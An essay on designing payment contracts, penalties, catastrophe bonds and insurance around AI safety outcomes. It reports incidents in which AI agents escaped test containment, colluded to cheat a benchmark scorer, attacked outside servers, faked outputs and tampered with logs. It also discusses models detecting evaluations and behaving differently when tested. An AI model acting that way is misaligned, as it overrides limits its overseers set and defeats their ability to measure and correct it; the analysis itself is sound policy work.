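A mutual fund's return is easy to write into a contract. SEC rules specify in advance how the adviser must calculate it, and stock exchanges with no stake in the fee supply the prices. The adviser picked the shares, so apart from luck, the return is the result of the adviser's decisions. The measuring period has fixed start and end dates, and a published index shows what an ordinary investor would have earned over the same period.

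A payment can sensibly depend on an AI outcome only if the outcome has a definition fixed in advance, an observer other than the paid party, a way to attribute the result, a time limit and a benchmark. None of the obvious candidates has all five.

### Reported incidents

The simplest outcome to tie payment to is the number of incidents a developer reports in a year. Injury records suggest that staff may suppress reports to protect a bonus, but a developer can also keep its count low without hiding anything, by not looking very hard for incidents.

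In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three cases where its Claude models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material to share with METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

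If a contract had charged $10 million for each incident found, the first search would have cost Anthropic $30 million and the later one another $10 million. A developer that never searched would have paid nothing. A contract based on incident counts therefore also has to specify which records to search, what method to use and who runs the search. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. That would help, but the developer would still keep the logs.

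The parties must also agree on what counts as one incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. If the developer had to pay for each incident, it would count this as one, while the other party would count nine.

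### Legal definitions

Borrowing a definition from the law would stop either side from writing one that suits it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
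- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

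New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice California's. But it also covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, so a contract that borrows a statutory definition should specify which version of the law it uses.

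Numerical thresholds are easy to game in borderline cases. A developer could argue that 80 injuries came from two separate incidents of 40 each, both too small to count. Words like "materially" are a bigger problem. They cause little trouble in a reporting law, because a developer can simply report any doubtful case. But in a contract their meaning could determine who gets $100 million, and both sides would hire lawyers to argue about it.

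The reports wouldn't help a payer much. California's public summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so nobody could use them to compare developers.

### What failed in the Hugging Face break-in?

A plainer clause might charge a developer whenever one of its models enters another organisation's computer system without permission. It would have applied several times in 2026.

The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found in the transcripts. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on an internal server. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed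 to be isolated from each other, used the board to help each other cheat. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most often to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

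The clause clearly applies, but the model, the test and the containment all failed. The agents attacked a company unrelated to their task, and OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. Sabin reports that some agents earned rewards in training after exploiting their environment, including one that copied the answer from the program it was supposed to recreate.

The test pushed them in the same direction. METR and Redwood estimated that agents could not exploit 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs through the intended flaw, so many agents faced a task with no honest solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" alongside misalignment and the coverage of its safeguards.

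The agents escaped containment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that hosted their message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool had warned OpenAI about agents that were already using such a board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

If the contract is with OpenAI as a whole, it hardly matters which of these was to blame, because OpenAI trained the model, chose the test and ran the containment. It matters a great deal if the contract is with one team, because the people who trained the model could blame the containment, the security staff could blame a flaw in another company's software, and both could blame the benchmark. An outside evaluator should lose money only if its own verdict was wrong. An evaluator that had called the model an excellent hacker would have been right, so it should not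 lose money.

OpenAI's explanation of the break-in also changed. The company first treated it mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A contract might therefore have charged the security team if it settled in July, but the people who trained the model if it settled in September.

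### Should incidents during tests count?

Developers would probably ask to exclude anything that happens during testing. This sounds fair, because tests are meant to bring out bad behaviour where it does no harm. The table applies three possible definitions to the Hugging Face attack, AISI's exercise and a June breach in which an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system.

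| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to an outsider's system | Counts | Counts | Unclear, as the worst attack was only an attempt |
| The same, but not during tests or training | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| California's critical safety incident | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

The exclusion would remove every case. Even the Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). California's definition would cover few of the cases, if any, because none is known to have injured anyone. The Hugging Face attack might qualify as deception of the developer, since agents faked some outputs and tried to tamper with logs. But Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans and were mostly trying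 to fool an automatic scorer.

Without the exclusion, a developer could cut its bill by testing less, because a model can't break out of a hacking test it never takes. The contract would need to cover incidents during tests and require a minimum amount of testing.

The developer would then sometimes pay for other people's mistakes. All four incidents that Anthropic found happened in tests built by one outside partner, which were connected to the open internet only because of a misconfiguration. AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, as was its standard practice at the time. It has since tightened its security and also investigated how the model's alignment contributed. An evaluator whose fee rose when its warnings came true would have a reason to leave its tests connected to the internet.

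### Who decides what happened?

An arbitrator could divide the blame, but the developer holds most of the evidence. OpenAI chose 7 to 13 July as the period METR and Redwood would examine, and their agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. A contract whose payment depended on whether containment had failed could not have relied on their report. METR and Redwood also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down.

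None of this makes the investigation a poor one. According to the copy in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on site for a total of six days and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they were free to answer only questions about the agents' behaviour, and payment under a contract would depend on who was at fault.

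Even the raw records need checking. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the dataset, contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked. The agents were trying out the method, and their fakes were easy to notice. The investigators saw no successful edits of the original records, but a later model might hide its changes better.

Redactions can matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated how quickly the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but neither side should accept a bill based on evidence it cannot see. The contract would need an arbitrator whom both sides trusted to read the full version.

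### Which payment period does an old breach belong to?

If a payment had depended on the Medicare breach, the dates in the contract would have mattered. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events, using emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
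| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |

Suppose a yearly contract ended on 31 August. The breach and OpenAI's discovery of it would both fall in the old year, but the government heard about it in the new one. If the contract counted a breach in the year the government was notified, OpenAI could have pushed the penalty into the next year by delaying its email to the government. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed for any such reason, but this contract would create a reason to delay. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health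 department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

Using the date of the breach removes that choice. But if the year ended on 30 June, the payer would have settled the fee about ten weeks before learning of the breach. It would therefore need to hold back part of the fee or have a right to reclaim it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so a year seems a sensible minimum for either arrangement.

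The contract could also charge for delay. At $100,000 a day, the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September would have cost OpenAI $2.9 million. But a charge that starts at discovery discourages searching, so it would work only if a search were compulsory.

Even the date of the breach depends on the time zone. Albanese dated it to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The released documents put it at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. Both dates can be right, so a contract would need to specify a time zone.

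### Test scores

Test scores avoid most of these disputes. They are exactly defined, an outsider can run the test on a chosen day, and a well-contained test hurts nobody. But a developer can game a score by training its model on similar questions, much as a nuclear plant could chase a better grade from its regulator. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a newer problem.

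AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a narrower figure. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema points out.

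A developer could collect a bonus for a new version of a model that is better at detecting tests but no safer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and in 20% of the others. If it classifies 96% of tests as tests, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of tests. If it classifies only 10% of ordinary use as tests, it misbehaves in about 18% of ordinary use. Suppose the next version is identical except that it classifies 99% of tests as tests. Its measured rate falls to about 1.2%, but its rate in ordinary use is still about 18%.

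A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the AISI exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real.

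If that is right, a bad score is better evidence than a good one. Symmetric payment would weight both equally and so overpay for good scores. This problem will probably grow, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

The model can also cheat when nobody at the developer wants it to. The ExploitGym agents had a universal method of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. A developer paid for high scores on that benchmark would have had a financial incentive not to look closely at how the agents got them.

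### Attacks by a second team

A payment could instead depend on how long a hired team takes to break a model's safeguards. AISI's red-teamers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. The payer and the team can define success in advance, and the result is easy to attribute to the developer because the safeguards are its own.

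But attackers improve too. Suppose one team took two hours to break last year's model and another takes six hours to break this year's. The safeguards may be three times as strong, or the teams may differ in skill. To find out, the payer could ask the second team to attack the old model as well. If that takes one hour, the safeguards have improved sixfold by this measure. The second team should be new to both models, since anyone who broke the old one last year will remember how.

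This measure gives the payer a benchmark that adjusts for the attackers' skill, unlike the other candidates. It works only if the developer keeps the old model running and gives the team equal access to both models. The developer could still game it by making the model refuse almost everything, so the contract would have to require a check that the model still answers harmless questions. The measure covers only what people can make a model do, so it would have missed agents that set up their own message board.

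### Findings of a repeat audit

An evaluator's fee could depend on whether a second team reaches the same findings, as with the back-checks in Gujarat. The second team needs the same access and time as the first, or it may find more problems just because it could look in more places.

A payer could not check this from most evaluation reports. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation. The average was 1.15 for the procedures used, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that the work was bad. But a payer can't fairly cut the first team's fee for missing a flaw without knowing whether the team had two days or two months.

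Evaluators could make narrower claims so that a second team is more likely to confirm them. "The model did not answer these 20 questions" is much easier to confirm than "the model cannot help an amateur make a virus", but much less useful. Two teams restricted to the same week of logs would also tend to agree, regardless of what happened in other weeks. The payer should therefore set the scope before either team starts, and preferably draw some of the second team's tests at random from a list that the first team never sees.

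### The missing index

A payer can use a share index to separate a company's performance from the market's movements, because exchanges publish prices for thousands of companies. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they search for incidents and describe them differently. A payer would have to choose whether to compare a developer's results with a fixed target, its own past record or the record of its peers.

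Suppose a developer had 10 incidents in 1 billion agent tasks last year and 18 in 3 billion this year. Its peers average 4 incidents per billion tasks.

| Benchmark | Reference | This year's result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, total incidents | 10 | 18 | Penalty |
| Own record, incidents per billion tasks | 10 | 6 | Bonus |
| Peers, incidents per billion tasks | 4 | 6 | Penalty |

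A fixed total for incidents penalises a developer for growing. The public may want this, since the victims of 18 incidents gain nothing from the tasks that went well. But somebody has to choose the total, and it soon goes out of date. A fixed total also gives a developer a reason to pass its riskiest customers to another company, which does not improve safety.

Some fixed targets also rule out symmetric payment. If the target for serious break-ins is zero, no developer can beat it, so the contract can only penalise. The payer could make a bonus possible by setting the target at, say, one break-in every two years, so that a developer with none would earn one. But a government that did this would have to explain why its target allowed for any break-ins.

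Rates allow for growth in use, but a developer can lower them by adding trivial tasks. If the developer in the example added 1.5 billion such tasks, its rate would fall from 6 to 4 per billion and the penalty would disappear. Growing capability distorts rates upward, because a task that once took an agent a minute may be replaced by one that takes all day and gives it far more opportunities to do harm. Counting hours of work instead of tasks would correct for longer tasks, but not for how much damage a more capable agent can do in an hour.

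Nobody else's secrecy affects a benchmark based on the developer's own record. But a good year makes the next year's benchmark harder to beat, so the developer gains by saving some improvements for later. A bad year makes the next benchmark easier. If OpenAI's benchmark were its record in 2026, it could collect a bonus in 2027 for avoiding another incident like the one at Hugging Face, much as some fund advisers profited from easy benchmarks. Better searching would also look like worse safety. A developer that went from finding 20% of its incidents to finding 60% would count three times as many, even if the actual number hadn't changed.

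Comparing a developer with its peers removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone, such as a new method of attack that works on all models. But with so few companies, one company's bad year can change another's pay. Suppose five peers each have a rate of 4, so a developer with a rate of 6 gets a penalty. If one peer's rate jumps to 24, the average rises to 8 and the developer gets a bonus without having changed anything. If every company cuts corners to keep up and all their rates double together, nobody's pay falls. For someone worried about a race between developers, this is probably the worst of the three benchmarks to use alone.

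A government could choose the benchmark itself. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the government would audit the regulators against its targets. These targets would include both numbers, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, and principles, such as a reasonably low accident rate for autonomous vehicles.

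Under the proposal, a body that answers to voters sets the definition and the benchmark. The proposal also adds an observer other than the developer, but this observer is a private regulator that sells its services to the companies it oversees, so it could face the same pressure as a rating agency. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator might oversee. The proposal relies on licences, but a government could add a symmetric fee that rises when a regulator's clients beat the target and falls when they miss it. To calculate the fee, the government would first need to turn any principle, such as "reasonably low", into a number.

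A numerical target works best for frequent events. If a bank handles 10 million transactions a month and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, its regulator can be judged on about 1,000 cases of fraud each month. If serious break-ins by an AI developer's agents happen twice a year, it would take 500 years to accumulate 1,000 cases.

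## Can any payment reach rare, catastrophic harm?

Equal gains and losses give a developer very little reason to prevent a disaster that probably won't happen anyway. Suppose a developer gains $1 million for a year without a disaster and loses $1 million for a year with one. A careful developer, whose risk is 0.1% a year, expects 0.999 × $1 million − 0.001 × $1 million = $998,000. A careless one, whose risk is 1%, expects $980,000. Being careful therefore raises the developer's expected payment by $18,000 a year, enough to pay one researcher for about two weeks at the salaries Anthropic offers.

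Care is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the gap between the two payments, which comes to 0.009 × $2 million = $18,000 here. A larger penalty widens the gap.

| Penalty for a disaster | Careful developer expects | Careless developer expects | Value of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $998,000 | $980,000 | $18,000 |
| $10 million | $989,000 | $890,000 | $99,000 |
| $99 million | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |

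With a penalty of $99 million, the careless developer only breaks even on average, given a 99% chance of gaining $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $99 million. For a risk of one in 10,000, the break-even penalty would be almost $10 billion. A fulcrum fee can use equal sums because funds finish above and below their index about equally often.

### How little a clean record proves

A payer would need a long record to learn from experience which developers are careful. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of 14%, the chance of 20 clean years is about 5%, so 20 clean years give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the yearly risk. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean model-years (a model-year is one model in use for one year), and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A developer with five models in use would need about 60 clean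 years to reach the 1% bound.

This calculation assumes that every model-year carries the same risk and that the results are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold. A clean record for last year's models is weak evidence that more capable ones are safe. Models from one developer also share training methods and safeguards, so 20 of them may fail together or not at all.

Suppose the payer knows that half of developers are careful and half careless, with the risks above. The chance of 20 clean years is 98% for a careful developer and 82% for a careless one. Such a record should raise the payer's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to only 55%.

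### How an impostor can copy a good record

A manager or developer can also deliberately produce a clean record by taking on a hidden risk of a rare loss. Foster and Young (2007) explained this in *The Hedge Fund Game* with Oz, a fictional fund manager with no investing skill.

1. Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat US Treasury bills, which yield 4%, by at least ten percentage points.
2. He sells about 111 bets on an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event happens.
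3. He puts the investors' money and the $11.1 million from the bets into Treasury bills, so he can pay every buyer if he has to.
4. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. Otherwise, Oz pays out $111 million and leaves the investors with about $4.5 million.

On average the investors earn about 4% before fees, which they could have got by buying Treasury bills themselves. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the Treasury rate, and expects to collect more than $19 million over five years. There is a 59% chance that the event does not happen in that time and nobody finds out what Oz was doing.

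Oz could copy any other record in the same way. To appear to multiply investors' money by x relative to a benchmark, he needs a fair bet that pays x times the stake with probability 1/x and nothing otherwise. Beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years multiplies the money by 1.34 relative to the benchmark, so he can copy that record with a 74% chance of success. More frequent reports don't make this harder, because copying a year of daily returns has the same chance of success as copying the yearly total.

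Postponing the bonus doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund is paid nothing for ten years and then receives 20% of the fund's lead over a benchmark that has doubled. An impostor who fakes a lead of 3% a year has a 74% chance of receiving $13.8 million and a 26% chance of receiving nothing. A clawback, which takes back earlier bonuses after a loss, can at worst reduce the impostor's bonuses to zero. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, concluded that managers can still game such reforms unless investors can also see their positions and strategies. An investor who could see the 111 bets would know about the risk before a crash.

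A penalty gives the impostor something to lose, but it also deters skilled managers. Suppose a skilled manager can reliably beat the benchmark by 25% in a year, and the contract requires $10 million in escrow, which a third party holds and hands over if the fund fails. The skilled manager could have earned an extra $2.5 million by investing that $10 million, so will take the job only if the fee exceeds $2.5 million. The impostor succeeds with probability 1/1.25, or 80%, and otherwise loses the $10 million. The impostor also needs a fee above $2.5 million to profit on average, because 80% of $2.5 million equals 20% of $10 million. Any escrow large enough to keep out impostors who care only about average pay therefore keeps out skilled managers too.

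AI developers and evaluators can imitate a good record without selling bets. A developer that leaves out an expensive safeguard against a rare failure saves money every year, much as Oz collects money from his buyers. When the failure happens, other people bear most of the loss. An evaluator that approves every model without testing it will also look good as long as incidents stay rare.

The result about penalties applies less well to evaluators, however, because skill at testing models doesn't help anyone earn 25% on the money in escrow. Suppose an evaluator must deposit $50 million for a year, which costs it $2.5 million in lost returns whether it is careful or not. A careful evaluator spends $200,000 on its investigation and expects to lose $50,000 of the deposit, so it needs a fee of at least $2.75 million. An impostor spends nothing on testing but expects to lose $500,000, so it needs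 at least $3 million. A fee of $2.9 million would attract only careful evaluators, but most of it would go to replacing their lost returns, and few evaluators have $50 million to set aside.

### When the loser cannot pay

A penalty deters the paid party only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. So a company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and then spend too little on safety.

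A small evaluator with $2 million faces the same problem. Under the contract with the $99 million penalty, it could lose only $2 million, so care would be worth $27,000 a year to it instead of $900,000. An investigation that cost $200,000 would no longer be worthwhile.

A large developer could easily pay $99 million. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, although it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. But a disaster might cost $1 trillion, and $131 billion would cover only 13% of that. Shareholders would lose money as their shares fell, but no more than the shares were worth.

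Laws and contracts can set much lower limits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 caps its financial penalties at $1 million. A developer with revenue of $3.7 billion a month earns that in about 12 minutes. According to the 2026 CSIS report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to what it paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $100,000 a year could therefore recover at most $100,000 for most kinds of harm, however large the damage. These limits don't bind third parties who sue over their injuries, however, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed indemnities (promises to cover another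 party's losses) that have no cap.

Shavell found that limited assets matter less when the law penalises only negligence. Suppose spending $10 million would halve a 1% risk of a $10 billion disaster. If a developer must pay for any disaster it causes, the spending reduces its expected payment by 0.5% of its assets, so the spending is worthwhile only if it has at least $2 billion. If it must pay only when it was careless, the spending removes the whole 1% risk of having to pay, and $1 billion is enough. A payment contract could follow the same rule, but someone would have to decide what counts as proper care, which outsiders find hard to judge in AI.

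A penalty due after human extinction would cost the developer nothing, whatever amount the contract specifies, because nobody would be left to collect it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The developer's staff have other reasons to avoid extinction, including their own survival, but the contract adds almost nothing to those reasons. It could affect this risk only by tying payment to something that happens earlier.

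### Setting the money aside first

One remedy is to require a company to hold enough assets to cover the harm it could cause before it may do anything dangerous. Shavell warned that this can exclude companies that ought to operate. If a chemical plant has an expected harm of $100,000 but could in rare cases cause $2 million in damage, requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who could afford the expected harm. The same rule in AI would favour the largest developers and exclude nearly all evaluators.

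Another remedy is to make other companies pay too. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for AI companies to bear part of the cost of each other's catastrophes, which would give them a reason to monitor one another and share safety technology. They might set up a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have. Five developers with $100 billion each could then cover $500 billion. If they split every bill equally, the developer that caused a disaster would pay only a fifth, so the others should probably pay only after that developer's own money has run out. Shavell's condition for extending liability is that the additional parties can influence the one causing the risk, but rival developers may have little influence over each other.

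Catastrophe bonds raise the money from investors instead. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose it.

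The article assumes that the expected loss is 2% of the fund each year. Investors would want that 2% plus four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

The bond would compensate victims, but it wouldn't penalise the developer for a disaster, because investors would bear the loss. The incentive for safety comes from the yearly fee, which would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety practices. If a better score cut the expected loss from 2% to 1%, the fee on $100 million of cover would halve, from $10–14 million to $5–7 million. That saving is a much stronger incentive than the $1 million fall in expected damage, and the developer gets it every year without waiting for a catastrophe.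 As with Arbel's tax credit, though, developers would have a reason to look for a lenient scorer.

According to the article, weak demand for the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers assume. But investors who own AI shares might refuse the bonds even if they thought the risk was small. The article acknowledges that a catastrophe would probably push down AI shares, so these investors would lose money on both.

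### Charging for near misses

A payer could penalize developers before a disaster happens by charging for near misses, such as a model that escapes its test environment but does no serious damage. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every disaster, and care reduces both in the same proportion. On average, the careless developer then has one near miss a year and the careful developer has one every ten years. A charge of $1 million for each near miss makes care worth $900,000 a year, as much as the $99 million penalty did. Many more companies could afford the smaller charge.

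Near misses also provide evidence sooner. If they happen independently, a careful developer has a 61% chance of going five years without one, while a careless developer has less than a 1% chance.

All of this depends on near misses and disasters having the same causes, which was not true of injuries and the explosion on Deepwater Horizon. A developer that blocked only the kinds of near miss the contract counts could match Oz's record. Staff might also fail to report near misses, as happens with workplace injuries, so the payer would need its own access to the logs.

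The article on catastrophe bonds suggests a compromise for disputed cases. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set limit, would move money into escrow, and a court would decide later whether to release it. If a developer had to put its own money into escrow, the penalty would be immediate, but it would also fall on blameless developers. Freezing $500 million for two years would cost a developer about $50 million at 5% a year, even if the court returned every dollar.

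### Putting insurers' money behind the assessment

Liability insurance replaces a rare, enormous penalty with a regular premium. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion. A fair premium for full cover is $100 million a year if the annual risk is 1%, and $10 million if it is 0.1%. If the insurer can tell these risks apart, a developer that reduces its risk from 1% to 0.1% saves $90 million a year.

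Developers may not buy this cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for a $100,000 policy would cover losses that a person with $30,000 could never have paid. Making insurance compulsory solves that problem but can create a worse one if the insurer can't observe how careful developers are. It then charges careful and careless developers the same premium, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell describes a power company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. The company might have paid for extra inspections when its own $200 million was at risk, but might not once it is insured.

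AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance as an alternative to licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain such verifiers, and Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five. The article objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An insurer also takes the developer's money, but it has to pay if it underestimates the risk.

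This is a good argument, because an insurer has the lopsided contract that rare harm requires. If it charges $1 million for $100 million of cover, it gains $1 million in a year without a disaster and loses $99 million in a year with one. It breaks even on the careless developer and expects to earn $900,000 from the careful one, so it has a reason to pay for a thorough evaluation before it agrees to provide cover. An evaluator hired by the insurer could earn a flat fee and would have no reason to please the developer.

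But an insurer that lacks the money to pay claims is in Oz's position, collecting premiums until the disaster comes. Regulators therefore require insurers to hold reserves. An insurance executive whose yearly bonus depends on profits could still prefer to sell generous policies, since the losses will probably come after someone else has taken over.

Someone who works for an AI insurer makes a further case for insurance in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by the Institute for Law & AI. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire that doesn't spread, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise fund safety research that they could all use.

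### What will insurers cover now?

Insuring many customers is dangerous if one event can harm them all at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never face more than 150. If all the customers use the same AI model and one flaw hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but $150 million in reserves is enough only if the claims are independent.

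Insurers are mostly backing away from covering AI. CSIS cites a report that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, and says that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses had not checked their policies.

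A small specialist market does offer AI cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated, a small-scale version of the arrangement that supporters of insurance want. Before offering terms, underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their AI. The specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The leading developers need far more insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to about $300 million in cover, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for. Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

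Insurance cover of $300 million is too small to change a release date. Cutting the risk of a full claim by one percentage point lowers the fair premium by $3 million a year, while a month's delay cost the developer in the earlier example about $184 million. The policy would have to cover $18.4 billion for one year's saving to match that cost. At present, insurance is more likely to influence the businesses that use AI than the companies that build the most advanced models.

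Governments have stepped in before when losses were too large or too closely linked for private insurers, as the US did with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear accidents and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the attacks of September 2001. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for AI, together with a national database of AI incidents and licensed verifiers, so that insurers can learn what they are covering. It notes that nuclear power is an easier case, with roughly a hundred US reactors at known sites under one regulator.

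A free government backstop would weaken the incentive insurance is supposed to create. If the government pays for everything above $10 billion, the developer and its insurer treat a $1 trillion disaster as a $10 billion one. The government could instead charge each developer for this coverage according to its risk. If the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster were 0.1%, a fair charge for the remaining $990 billion would be $990 million a year. At 1%, it would be $9.9 billion. Those sums are large enough to change a developer's decisions, but setting the charge would require knowing which risk estimate was right.
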